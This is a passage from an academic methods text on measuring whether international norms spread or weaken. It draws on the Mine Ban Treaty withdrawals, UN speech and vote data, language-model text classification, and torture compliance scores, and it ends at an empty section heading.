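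The states still outside the land mine treaty in 2008 included the United States, Russia and China, which had objected from the start. Once only such objectors remain outside a treaty, researchers can tell little from the total number of members about whether the norm is gaining or losing strength among them. They can learn more from which parts of the treaty members decline to accept, what interpretations they attach, and whether they leave.

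### Reservations and interpretive declarations

A reservation is a state's declaration, on joining a treaty, that it does not accept part of it. Reservations are useful evidence because they show which part of a norm a state rejects. For example, several governments joined the 1979 convention on discrimination against women but entered reservations exempting their family law. A count of parties would include these governments among the norm's supporters without showing the exemption.

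Other parties can object that a reservation defeats the purpose of the treaty, as Sweden did in several of these cases. An objection shows that a government is willing to defend the norm against another party. Silence is much weaker evidence of a government's position, because under the Vienna Convention a state that does not object within twelve months counts as having accepted the reservation. It may have agreed with the reservation, been indifferent to it or had too few lawyers to review it.

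The Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations, so their absence does not indicate how strongly members support it. Some states instead declared how they understood its terms. The treaty forbids members to assist anyone in a prohibited activity, which worried countries whose troops serve alongside Americans. Canada, the United Kingdom, Poland and the Czech Republic each declared that just taking part in joint operations with a state outside the treaty does not count as assistance. Australia went further by defining "use" as physically laying mines, which leaves its forces free to benefit indirectly from mines that others have laid.

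The states that made these declarations accept the ban but dispute exactly what it covers. The declarations still matter for measurement, because the norm these states accept is narrower than "have nothing to do with anti-personnel mines".

A statement labelled a "reservation" does not always show resistance to a treaty's norm. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, applies that label to statements by thirteen states. Seven of the statements concern joint operations. Argentina's is about the Falkland Islands, and Mauritius's is about British rule over the Chagos Archipelago. Chile promises to apply the ban early, so coding its statement as resistance would record an extra commitment as a refusal.

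### Withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania was the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to withdraw in 2024, citing regional security, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. On 27 June 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026. ITF, a Slovenian mine-action organisation, notes that these were the first withdrawals since the treaty entered into force.

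All five governments said they needed mines to protect their borders. They saw the threat as coming from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

Instead of withdrawing, Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, and cited the Vienna Convention as its authority. It had reason not to withdraw in the ordinary way, because under article 20 of the treaty a state at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. In 2016 and 2018 Ukraine had notified the United Nations that it could not guarantee compliance in territory under Russian occupation. With the suspension, it went further and claimed a right not to comply.

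Other members treated withdrawal and suspension differently. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, delegates widely expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, which the treaty permits (Donmez, 2025, *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*). They rejected Ukraine's suspension outright and reaffirmed that the obligations apply during armed conflict. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the states that sent formal objections. On the second day of the meeting, Norwegian People's Aid (2025), which clears mines and campaigns against them, warned that tolerating a suspension would endanger other disarmament treaties, including the one on chemical weapons. The members' firm response is evidence that they still regard the rule as binding, although defending a legal principle was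 easier than persuading frightened neighbours of Russia to stay.

Lebanon then acceded in the middle of an armed conflict, after years of citing its security situation as the reason for staying out. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) urged others to follow, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion* contrasted the decision with those of the five states that left. In the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon joins global anti landmine treaty reinforcing international norm in challenging times*, the treaty's president took the accession as proof that the stigma against mines "continues to grow". One accession is too little evidence for that claim, but it does show that a government facing a serious threat can still accept the ban.

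The number of parties has fallen by only two since the start of 2025, from 164 to 162. This understates the damage, because the states that left intend to have mines, while the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined in 2025, were never likely to lay any. On the other hand, the five withdrawals were not independent judgements, because three governments gave notice on the same day and all five faced the same neighbour.

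The withdrawals closely follow geography. At the start of 2025, eight parties had a land border with Russia. Five have since withdrawn, Ukraine has declared a suspension, and only Norway and Belarus, Russia's ally, have done neither. No party elsewhere has withdrawn. Late joining fits the withdrawals almost as well. The five joined between 2003 and 2012, after at least 130 other states, when the life-cycle model predicts that governments join more from social pressure than from conviction. But fear of Russia could explain both why they joined late and why they left. Norway ratified in 1998 and has stayed, which is consistent with either explanation.

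Whether these withdrawals show decline or an exception depends partly on how the norm is worded. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances". A government that leaves because it may need mines against an invader rejects that rule, even if it still thinks armies should ordinarily do without them. So the absolute ban has lost support along Russia's border, but a weaker norm with an exception for grave threats may have survived there. Worldwide, the record up to December 2026 looks more like a regional retreat than a general decline. Withdrawals by states that face no comparable threat would be a reason to change that assessment, particularly if other members stopped expressing regret.

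### Motives, conduct and norms without treaties

The treaty record contains dates and legal statements, which can be identical for governments with very different motives. Turkmenistan ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in January 1998, six months before Norway, which had hosted the final negotiations. The earlier date does not show that Turkmenistan's government cared more about the ban. A state may join to please an aid donor, to gain standing, or because it has no mines to give up.

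Treaty membership also does not show whether parties comply or how non-parties behave, so both need separate evidence. Global Rift notes that for years even major powers outside the Mine Ban Treaty largely avoided using anti-personnel mines. If the norm caused that restraint, it influenced states that the treaty record lists only as non-parties.

Some norms have little or no treaty record among the states whose conduct matters most. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars attribute this partly to a taboo. Dozens of states without nuclear weapons have joined a treaty prohibiting them, which entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has. Ratifications therefore don't show whether nuclear-armed governments recognise a norm against use, so a researcher has to examine what those governments say.

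## What states say in international forums

Governments that refuse to join a treaty often still have to speak about its subject in public. All nine nuclear-armed states, for example, belong to the United Nations, where they give speeches, vote on resolutions and explain their votes. The UN publishes records of these statements and votes, so researchers can track how nearly all governments have responded to a norm over decades. The records show what a government wants others to hear, which may differ from what it believes.

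### Speeches, resolutions and votes

Every September, leaders and ministers address the UN General Assembly in the General Debate. Grzyb, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024) assembled 10,679 of these speeches from 1946 to 2023 in *Mining United Nations General Assembly Debates*. Speakers choose their own subjects, so a speech shows what a government thinks worth raising, but mentioning a norm does not mean the government accepts it. Democracy Without Borders' *Championing democracy at the UN* reports that more than three-quarters of the world's countries mentioned democracy in these debates between 2015 and 2023, including countries that are hardly democratic.

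The Security Council discusses particular crises, so its debates show whether governments will apply a norm to a real case. *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025) presents a dataset of every available public transcript from 1946 to 2024, with more than 100,000 speeches. Only fifteen states sit on the Council at any time, and others speak by invitation. An apparent rise in support for a norm may therefore come from a change in which states spoke.

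A resolution shows what the governments that negotiated it could accept at the time. Gifkins (2016), in *R2P in the UN Security Council*, explains that diplomats prefer wording that states have accepted before because it is easier to agree on. A phrase that took months to negotiate can reappear in dozens of later resolutions. Gifkins argues that each repetition reaffirms the phrase's meaning. This is plausible, but ten repetitions of an agreed phrase are weaker evidence than ten separate decisions would be.

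Recorded votes show how each state voted, and explanations of vote give the reasons. A government may vote for a resolution and then explain that it does not accept one paragraph, or vote against a text whose principle it shares because the text singles out an ally. A researcher who looked only at the votes would misread the government's position in both cases.

When the General Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus, no state has asked for a vote, so the record does not show who would have abstained or what the sponsors gave up to avoid a vote. Security Council members do vote, but unanimity there can be just as hard to interpret, because sponsors consult the other members first and adjust the draft. Scherzinger's *One Theme to Unite them all* puts the share of unanimous resolutions at 67% at the end of 2022. In April 2006, for example, the Council unanimously endorsed the responsibility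 to protect (R2P), the doctrine about mass atrocities, in Resolution 1674, but the vote does not show how reluctant some members were. According to Gifkins, the endorsement took six months. China agreed only on condition that the Council copy the wording of the UN's 2005 World Summit, and Russia was the last permanent member to give way.

### From hand coding to topic models

Researchers can turn these texts into data in several ways. Mitrani, Adams and Noy (2022) warn of basic gaps in how international relations scholars apply and review computerised text analysis, so a study's checks on its labels matter as much as its findings.

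In hand coding, people read each text and label it, for example as "affirms the norm", using a researcher's codebook of definitions and rules. *The shifting salience of democratic governance* (2016) used this method on General Debate speeches from 1992 to 2014, with 1982 for comparison. It found that attention to democracy rose and fell, although scholars typically assume that it stayed high after the Cold War.

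The usual check on hand coding is whether people who work separately assign the same labels. Krippendorff's alpha corrects their agreement for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most passages in diplomatic speeches have nothing to do with the norm under study. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students judged whether texts from a study of UN speeches treated climate change as a security issue. Pairs of students agreed on 87% of the texts on average, but alpha was only 0.43. Because the label was rare, people assigning it at random in the same proportion would have agreed about 78% of the time.

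In a word count, a program counts how often the phrases on a researcher's list occur. Anyone with the same list gets the same count, but the list may not capture the norm. Gifkins counts the phrase "responsibility to protect" (R2P), close variants that name a government, and references to the two paragraphs of the 2005 summit document that set out the doctrine. Hehir (2024) objects to treating an oblique reference in a resolution as proof that R2P has advanced through the life cycle. In an earlier exchange, Hehir also accused two other scholars of defining R2P language too broadly. A researcher can check a list by reading a sample of the passages it finds, to see whether they concern the norm, and a sample of the rest, to see what it misses.

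Counts also need to be adjusted for the total amount of text. The Security Council passed 646 resolutions from 1946 to 1989 and more than 2,000 from 1990 to 2023, so almost any phrase will occur more often in the later period. Growth can also be uneven across terms. Bethke, Haass and Niemann (2024), in *The Language of Responsibility in the United Nations Security Council, 1946–2020*, found that the Council has assigned responsibility much more often since the Cold War, but only with a narrow set of terms.

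A topic model groups words or passages that tend to occur together, without needing a list of phrases from the researcher. It produces a set of topics and estimates how much each text concerns each one. Grzyb and colleagues compared an older method based on word frequencies with newer ones that represent the meaning of whole passages as numbers. They scored the models on coherence, meaning how well the words in a topic fit together, and diversity, meaning how much the topics differ. With 20 topics, the older method scored 0.40 for coherence and the best newer one scored 0.50. These scores show whether the topics look sensible, but someone still has to read the passages in a topic to find out whether it matches a norm.

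Sakamoto's *国際関係論研究における量的テキスト分析* ("quantitative text analysis in international relations research", 2025) applied a newer model to 1.06 million paragraphs from Security Council speeches. Humanitarian topics, such as protecting civilians and children in war, were rare during the Cold War. They rose sharply around 1999, peaked in about 2017 and then declined. The model measures attention to these topics, so a speech attacking a norm counts as much as one defending it.

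### Classifiers and large language models

A trained classifier can separate support for a norm from opposition to it. The researcher labels some texts by hand, and the classifier learns from them to predict the labels of the others. To validate it, she compares its predictions with human labels on texts that she kept out of the training.

Accuracy alone can mislead when a label is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages reject a norm, and a classifier finds 40 of them but also wrongly flags 48 others. It is 94% accurate, yet more than half of the passages it flags do not reject the norm. A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of flagged passages that are flagged correctly (here 45%), and recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds (here 80%). The F1 score, a common summary, combines the two and is 0.58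 here.

A researcher can give a large language model the codebook, sometimes with a few examples, and get back a label for each passage. This requires little or no training data and makes huge collections manageable, but the researcher still has to check the labels.

*Temporal Robustness of Large Language Models for Thematic Classification* (Mumtaz, Abdul Rauf and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on General Assembly speeches from 2014 to 2023. The models sorted 7,680 human-annotated themes into 12 policy areas. The best model, DeepSeek R1, classified 77% correctly, with an F1 score of 0.73. The models did much worse on overlapping categories such as governance and international cooperation. They also became less precise when diplomatic language was changing, as it did during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This is a problem for research on norms because a new norm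 usually brings new language, and errors that cluster in those years could create a false turning point or hide a real one. DeepSeek R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may do better.

Nakamura and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they do not treat human labels as the truth. They took one coding task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students then labelled all the texts using the same codebooks. In the seven tasks where people agreed most, agreement among the students averaged an alpha of 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had between 0.29 and 0.44. The models and the students also struggled with the same texts. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd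 workers, who agreed with the students less than the models did.

For one study of how officials discuss an adversary's domestic politics, a codebook with clearer definitions and rules raised the students' agreement (alpha) from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close. But the students had no training or practice together, so the results do not show that models match an expert team.

Nakamura and colleagues also propose reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous. If 300 of 1,000 speeches clearly support a norm and another 100 might, between 30% and 40% of the speeches support it. If the threshold is, say, one-third, this range is more honest than a single figure because it shows that support may or may not have reached the threshold.

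Some disputes do not fit a simple scale of support and opposition. In *Measuring Contestation and Support of the Liberal International Order*, Borck used language models to label passages from speeches in the lower houses of parliament in Brazil, Germany, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2025. The models labelled each passage as supportive, opposing or mixed on seven dimensions, including open markets, multilateralism and humanitarian intervention. Borck reports that they performed well across the categories and finds several hybrid forms of opposition, some of which focus mainly on economics while others attack multilateralism and liberal foreign policy. A single score would hide these differences, since someone who attacks free trade may still defend collective security. Parliamentary speeches are also a useful check on diplomatic statements,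 because politicians who praise a norm at the United Nations may attack it at home.

### The responsibility to protect after Libya

The responsibility to protect (R2P) took its name from an international commission's report in 2001, and the UN endorsed it at the 2005 summit. Under its three pillars, a state must protect its own population from mass atrocities, other states should help it to do so, and if it fails they should act together, with force if necessary. In March 2011 Security Council Resolution 1973 authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's intervention ended in the overthrow of the government, and many commentators concluded that R2P had lost its support.

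Maggie Powers tested this claim by hand-coding Security Council resolutions, statements by its president and records of open meetings from September 2005 to February 2014. She classified references to R2P as affirmative, negative, neutral or other, and by pillar. openDemocracy's *The Responsibility to Protect after Libya* (2014) summarises the results. Six resolutions referred to R2P up to and including Resolution 1973 on Libya, about one a year, and 15 did so in the following three years, about five a year. After Resolution 1973, 79 states affirmed R2P a total of 248 times in the Council, while only Nicaragua, Russia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela made explicitly negative remarks. Powers concluded that states had internalised the norm further.

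Other studies support part of this conclusion. Gifkins counts one resolution with R2P language in 2007–2010 and 26 in 2011–2014, and adds that this language became quicker and easier to negotiate. *Unbowed, unbent, unbroken* (Scherzinger 2023) used sentiment analysis to score the tone of Security Council speeches. Of the 130 states and six organisations that invoked R2P, 65% were positive on balance, and the overall level of affirmative language stayed stable. Tone is an imperfect measure of support, because a speaker who condemns a massacre and demands action under R2P may use mostly negative words.

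The growth in support looks less impressive when the pillars are separated. In the journal version of the study, Powers lists how often each speaker referred to each kind of responsibility. The lists from before the Libyan intervention add up to 75 references to a state's duty towards its own population and 74 to a duty shared with other states. The later lists add up to 85 and 42. Speakers had moved towards the part of the doctrine that requires least of other governments. Even Syria and Sudan used it to defend their own policies. The evidence for internalisation is therefore good for the first pillar and weak for intervention by force. Scherzinger, too, thinks further military action under R2P is unlikely, because the permanent members of the Council disagree about it. Jarvis (2025) notes in *Failure through Consensus Building* that continuing atrocities have increased scrutiny of the doctrine's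 status.

### Why silence is ambiguous

States talk about a norm most during a cascade, and seldom before advocates raise it or after states come to take it for granted. A low count of mentions can therefore come from a norm at either end of the life cycle, or from one that failed. For example, governments today rarely debate a worldwide ban on alcohol, although they have not internalised the temperance campaigners' cause.

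Sakamoto used a language model to sort 32,944 sentences about sovereignty from Security Council meetings between 1946 and 2024 into those that treated sovereignty as a right, those that treated it as a responsibility, and neutral ones. Talk of rights dominated throughout. Talk of responsibility became relatively more common in the late 1990s and early 2000s, then declined after 2010. Sakamoto reads this decline as evidence that the influence of the responsibility to protect (R2P) may not have lasted. But governments might also have stopped arguing that sovereignty entails responsibility because most of them now accepted it.

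Three other observations help to tell these explanations apart.

| | Early emergence | Cascade | Internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often states mention the norm | Seldom | Often | Seldom, except after a violation |
| Who speaks | Advocates and a few governments | Governments from many regions | Mostly governments responding to a particular case |
| How they use the norm | They argue for it | They argue for it and announce support | They use it as a premise |
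| Who opposes it | Many, if they take notice | A shrinking group | Almost nobody |

Researchers need to separate governments from other speakers. Sakamoto found that UN officials spoke of sovereignty as responsibility far more often than the permanent members of the Security Council did. Counting the two groups together would make states seem more enthusiastic than they were. A norm has spread further if its supporters include governments that used to resist it or that would bear its burdens.

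How speakers use a norm in an argument is even more informative. In *Linguistic Archaeology*, Harmon (2021) proposes using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to measure how far people take a belief for granted. The model divides an argument into a claim, the facts that support it, and the assumption, often unspoken, that connects them. A delegate who argues that governments ought to protect their people is making the norm a claim, while one who says that a government deserves sanctions because it has failed to protect its people is using the norm as an assumption. If the second kind of argument replaces the first over time, speakers have stopped defending the norm because they expect listeners to accept it. Coders or language models could label the two kinds, but a confident advocate may also use the norm as an assumption before others accept it.

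The level of opposition to a norm is useful evidence only when states have had a reason to oppose it, since a proposal may go unopposed because nobody has noticed it. Researchers should look for occasions that would provoke disagreement, such as a draft resolution that applies the norm to a new case, or a violation that a government has to excuse. In February 2014 Sudan told the Council that R2P was open to very different interpretations and contradicted states' primary responsibility for protecting their civilians. That responsibility is R2P's first pillar, so Sudan relied on part of the doctrine to attack it.

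Several people whom Powers interviewed said that wording on a state's own duty had become so common in resolutions that diplomats no longer discussed it in negotiations. Because diplomats kept approving the wording, their silence is much better evidence of internalisation than a fall in the number of speeches, at least for the first pillar.

### What votes measure

A simple way to compare states is to count how often they vote alike, but the result depends on the agenda. Suppose two states agree on every resolution about trade and disagree on every resolution about the Middle East. In a year with 80 trade votes and 20 Middle East votes, they agree 80% of the time. In a year with 40 trade votes and 60 Middle East votes, they agree 40% of the time, though neither has changed its position.

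The political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten addressed this problem in 2017 with a model of voting in the General Assembly. It gives each state a position on a single scale for each year, which they call an ideal point. In simplified form:

z = b × p + random variation

Here p is the state's position that year, and b measures how strongly a resolution divides states along the scale. A state votes yes if z is below a lower cut-off, no if z is above an upper one, and abstains if z is between them. The model estimates the positions and cut-offs together from all the votes. Many resolutions are reintroduced each year with nearly the same text, and the model keeps their cut-offs fixed so that it can attribute a changed vote to the state instead of the agenda.

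The scale mostly reflects how close a government is to the United States and the international order it has led. This makes it useful for studying alignment, but it does not measure acceptance of any single norm. Governments vote with allies, regional groups and aid donors, and they shield friends from criticism. Scherzinger notes that states may also offer one another side payments for votes. In *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset*, Yoel and Revolinsky (2026) found a correlation between this vote-based measure and how favourably American secretaries of state spoke about other countries.

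The estimates can still help researchers study a norm by showing which votes would be surprising. If a close American ally votes for a weapons ban that the United States opposes, alignment cannot easily explain the vote, and conviction or pressure at home becomes more likely. The same vote by a habitual opponent of the United States is weaker evidence of either. The method works only for norms that states still contest, because there are no recorded votes when the Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus. The norms with the widest support may therefore barely appear in voting data.

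## Compliance rates

A government can vote for every resolution against torture and still torture prisoners, so researchers have to look at what governments do. They often summarise this conduct as a compliance rate, which is the share of states, or of occasions, in which conduct matches what the norm requires, whatever the motive. Torture is the case they have studied most, though it is hard to measure because governments hide it.

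### From annual reports to scores

Most of the data comes from annual reports by Amnesty International, a human rights group, and the US State Department, which describe abuses country by country. Academic coders turn these reports into numbers. In the CIRI project, named after its founders David Cingranelli and David Richards, coders give each country a torture score for each year: 0 if torture was frequent, 1 if there was some, and 2 if there was none. They score political imprisonment, disappearances and killings outside the law in the same way. If the two reports differ, Amnesty's takes precedence, according to *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014).

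A second project, the Political Terror Scale, scores abuse from 1 (little or none) to 5 (widespread), with a separate score for each organisation's report. The project's *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines* warns against reading a score as a verdict on the country, because "we assign scores to reports and not to countries". Abuse that no monitor hears about cannot affect the score.

The cut-offs also favour small countries. A country scores 0 for torture if the reports describe at least 50 incidents, and can score 2 only if they describe none, whatever its population. Suppose monitors learn of an average of one case a year for every five million people. A country of 300 million would have about 60 reported cases and score 0. A country of one million would have no reported cases in about four years out of five and would score 2 in those years, even though the underlying rate is the same.

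### Ratification without better conduct

The UN Convention against Torture came into force in 1987. Several early studies found that states that had ratified it did not torture less, contrary to what researchers had expected.

One of the first studies of compliance rates was *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, who rated states' use of torture on a five-point scale using State Department reports from 1985 to 1999. States that had ratified human rights treaties tended to have worse records than states that had not. Hathaway argued that because the treaties are weakly enforced, a government can ratify one to express support for a norm and face few consequences for violating it.

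In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) analysed government repression from 1976 to 1999. Over that period, the average state ratified a growing share of the available human rights treaties, but monitors also reported a growing share of states as repressive. They call this a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify as window dressing, and membership can then protect them from outside pressure by making them look legitimate. But activists can use the same promises to press governments to behave better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui therefore estimated the effects of ratification and international civil society separately, and found that only international civil society improved conduct.

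The bleakest figures come from Powell and Staton's *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* (2009), which applied CIRI's torture scores to states that had ratified the convention without reservation. In an average year between 1987 and 2004, 83% of these states violated it, meaning that monitors reported at least one incident, and 42% violated it systematically, with 50 or more incidents. In the year they ratified, 81% of states were already in violation. The corresponding figures for democracies were only somewhat lower, at 77%, 30% and 78%.

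Powell and Staton doubt that ratification costs nothing, since in that case every state would ratify and none would bother with reservations. They put the cost in the national courts. In their model, a state that stays out of the treaty suffers in reputation, while one that ratifies and tortures suffers only if a victim sues successfully. A victim will sue if

q × b × k > d

where k is what the victim lost, b is the share of it that a court could restore, d is the cost of going to court, and q is the chance that the court is willing and able to act against the government. If the loss is 100, the recoverable share 60% and the cost 12, suing is worthwhile only if q is above 20%. Where courts are weaker than that, victims stay away, and a government that wants to torture does best to ratify first. It gets the reputation without the lawsuits.

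The 83% figure shows that ratification does not guarantee compliance. It doesn't show that the treaty had no effect, because that depends on how the same states would have behaved without it. A single report is enough to make a state a violator, so the figure counts a country with one known case the same as a country that tortures as policy. The 42% figure is the better guide to how many governments relied on torture.

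### How a stricter standard can hide improvement

Fariss argues that monitors have become stricter over the years, so a country has to behave better to earn the same score. Fariss calls the expectations that monitors apply the "standard of accountability" and gives three reasons why it has risen.

Monitors look harder for abuse than they once did. The torture section of the State Department's report on Guatemala had 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. CIRI's torture scores for those years were 0, 1 and 0, with 0 the worst, so the score worsened between 1991 and 2001 as the section grew more than sixfold. Monitors also look in more places, helped by more local organisations passing on what they find, and they count more acts as abuse. Amnesty at first concentrated on political prisoners and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had frequently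 made opponents disappear in the 1960s. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Selmouni v. France* that acts it had once classed as "inhuman and degrading treatment" might in future count as torture.

Guatemala is also one of Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's examples of empty promises. It had ratified all six core human rights treaties by 1992, and they write that violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. But the army's massacres of Maya villagers peaked in the early 1980s, and the civil war was nearing its end by the mid-1990s. The reported extreme seems to reflect a change in what monitors recorded more than a change in the army's conduct.

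In a hypothetical example, a government tortures 200 people in 1985 and monitors learn of 30% of the cases. In 2005 it tortures 80 people and monitors learn of 75%. The reports for both years describe 60 cases, so the country scores 0 each time, although torture has fallen by 60%.

Fariss's remedy is a latent-variable model, which treats a country's true conduct as an unknown quantity and estimates it from many imperfect indicators. For CIRI's torture score, the model comes down to two equations:

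P(score is 0) = F(a₁ − b × θ)

P(score is 0 or 1) = F(a₂ − b × θ)

Here θ is the country's actual respect for rights that year, with higher values meaning less abuse, and b measures how closely the score follows θ. The thresholds a₁ and a₂ separate the three scores. The function F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Earlier models kept the thresholds the same for every year. Fariss lets them shift from year to year for scores based on annual reports, to allow for monitors becoming stricter.

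In this example, b is 1 throughout. In an early year, θ is 0 and the thresholds are −1 and 1, so the country has a 27% chance of scoring 0, a 46% chance of scoring 1 and a 27% chance of scoring 2, for an average of 1. Twenty years later, θ has risen to 1, but the thresholds have also risen by 1, to 0 and 2, so the probabilities and the average are unchanged. If monitors had kept their old standard, the chances of scoring 0, 1 and 2 would now be 12%, 38% and 50%, and the average would be about 1.4.

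A researcher who sees only the scores cannot tell whether conduct and the standard both rose or both stayed the same, so the comparison needs something fixed. Fariss uses five records of extreme events, such as genocides, mass killings and political executions, and holds their thresholds constant in the model. The compilers of these records revise them as new evidence appears, whereas nobody corrects old annual reports.

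Across 9,267 country-year observations from 1949 to 2010, the model with shifting thresholds shows respect for rights deteriorating until the 1970s and then improving, while the version with fixed thresholds shows almost no change. The shifting version fits the data better, scoring 53,706 against 55,027 on a standard measure that penalises complexity. Lower scores are better on this measure, and a gap of 10 is substantial.

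### The sign of the ratification effect

The new estimates also changed the result for the torture convention. Fariss ran the same regression twice, controlling for democracy, income, population and the previous year's conduct. Ratification was associated with worse conduct when the thresholds were fixed, but with better conduct when they were allowed to shift. The reversal makes sense because both ratifications and the strictness of reports increased over time. Many ratifiers looked bad on the fixed-threshold scores partly because monitors were judging them in later, stricter years.

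The two estimates differ (p < 0.004), so conclusions about the treaty depend on how one measures conduct. The evidence that ratifiers behave better is weaker, because the positive estimate differs from zero only at p < 0.098, which misses the usual 5% cut-off. Fariss's *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) later reported a positive association for UN human rights treaties that held across a variety of measures and models. Neither article establishes that treaties cause better conduct. Governments that respect rights may be more willing to ratify, as Fariss acknowledges.

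### What the mass-killing data contribute

*Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (Cingranelli and Filippov 2018) argues that the improvement comes almost entirely from a decline in mass killing. Cingranelli and Filippov replaced all the data on lesser violations, including torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and Fariss's model still produced an identical improving trend. Their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* shows that five indicators of mass killing produce a similar trend on their own. When they changed the model so that every indicator could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Cingranelli was a founder of CIRI, so he was also defending scores he had helped create.

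Fariss (2019) replied in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* that critics had looked for the change in the wrong place, because the standard shifts when monitors write their reports, not when academics code them. Fariss also maintains that mass killing and lesser abuses belong to the same underlying process of repression. The reply's *Supplementary Appendix* denies that the model gives mass killings extra weight. The weights (b) for these events are practically the same whether or not the thresholds move, and only the thresholds (a) for the report-based scores are treated differently.

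Fariss seems to be right about the weights, but the test with random numbers does not depend on them. Thresholds that can move every year will absorb any general trend in the report-based scores, so the long-run trend has to come from the indicators with fixed thresholds, most of which record mass killing. If governments had given up massacres while torturing as much as before, the model would still show improving conduct and stricter monitors. Accepting the result for torture therefore requires believing that torture and mass killing rise and fall together. They may well do so during civil wars, but this is less obvious when police beat suspects in peacetime.

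The evidence that monitors became stricter is stronger than the evidence that torture declined. The growth of the reports and the European Court's ruling are both evidence of stricter monitoring that does not rely on the model. The coders do not seem to be responsible for the change, since an experiment with the Political Terror Scale's coders found no sign that their judgements had drifted. The tightening may have ended in about 2002, when the thresholds for the State Department scale stop moving in Fariss's appendix, which runs to 2015.

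The dispute over the long-run trend is unresolved because nobody has an independent count of torture to check either side against. Comparing countries in the same year is safer than comparing decades, although a closed country may look better than an open one simply because monitors cannot get in.

### Shorter American reports since 2025

In August 2025 the State Department published its human rights reports on 2024. An NPR analysis carried by Michigan Public (2025) found that they were about one-third the length of the previous year's, and that those on El Salvador and Moldova had shrunk by more than 75%. Officials had spent months deleting thousands of violations from the drafts. Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025) noted that many reports no longer mentioned the rights of women or of LGBTQ+ people. These cuts might make countries look better, if the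 length of earlier reports had made them look worse.

So far the averages have barely moved. The mean score based on State Department reports went from 2.40 for 2023 to 2.36 for 2024, and the mean based on Amnesty's reports went from 2.67 to 2.65. These means are calculated from the distributions in the Political Terror Scale's *2024 PTS Release* (2024) and its next release, and the sets of countries differ slightly between the years. One likely reason for the small change is that many of the missing sections dealt with elections, corruption and freedom of assembly, which the scale does not score.

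The averages could still hide changes for particular countries. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, complains that the new reports give isolated examples instead of full documentation, which lets governments claim that abuses are rare. On CIRI's torture scale, a 0 and a 1 differ in how often torture occurs. Anyone following a single country across 2024 should check its State Department score against scores based on other monitors' reports.

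### Compliance without a norm

Even when a compliance rate is accurate, states may be complying for reasons unrelated to the norm. Tonga keeps to the Mine Ban Treaty, but as an island state it has no land border to mine. A country without submarines automatically complies with the rules of submarine warfare. An army may refrain from using gas because its enemy could retaliate with gas. A government may also keep to a rule out of routine, because changing its procedures would take effort.

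Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe one school of thought that treats compliance with human rights law as pure coincidence, since states follow their interests and these sometimes match the law. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes think law has a moral pull, but they expect states to comply mostly because of inertia and because governments seldom ratify treaties against their own interests. On this view, a treaty that requires little of its members can have a high compliance rate.

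Habit is the hardest of these to separate from a norm, because Finnemore and Sikkink attribute internalisation partly to habit. The two can be distinguished by how people respond to a departure. If an army drops a routine and nobody objects, the routine was a habit rather than a norm.

A better test is to look for actors that had both the motive and the means to break the rule, and ask whether they complied and why. The United States had both after 2001, and it tortured detainees. Norway, which stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty when five other neighbours of Russia left, is a more promising case for the norm against land mines. It could easily afford mines, so it chose to go without them, but its conduct alone doesn't show why. The government may think mines are wrong or be reluctant to abandon a treaty it helped to create, or its generals may think mines would add little on a short border in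 the far north.

To choose between such explanations, researchers need evidence of how the decision was made. Military plans can show whether officers wanted the weapon, and cabinet papers can show whether anyone objected on principle or only warned of retaliation. The best evidence is a case in which a government accepted a real disadvantage, such as higher casualties, when its opponent could not have retaliated. A state may also hold back because it fears how allies or voters would react, so researchers have to ask whether that fear came from the norm. If voters would punish the government for using mines because they think mines are wrong, the norm is influencing even a cynical cabinet.

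### The denominator problem

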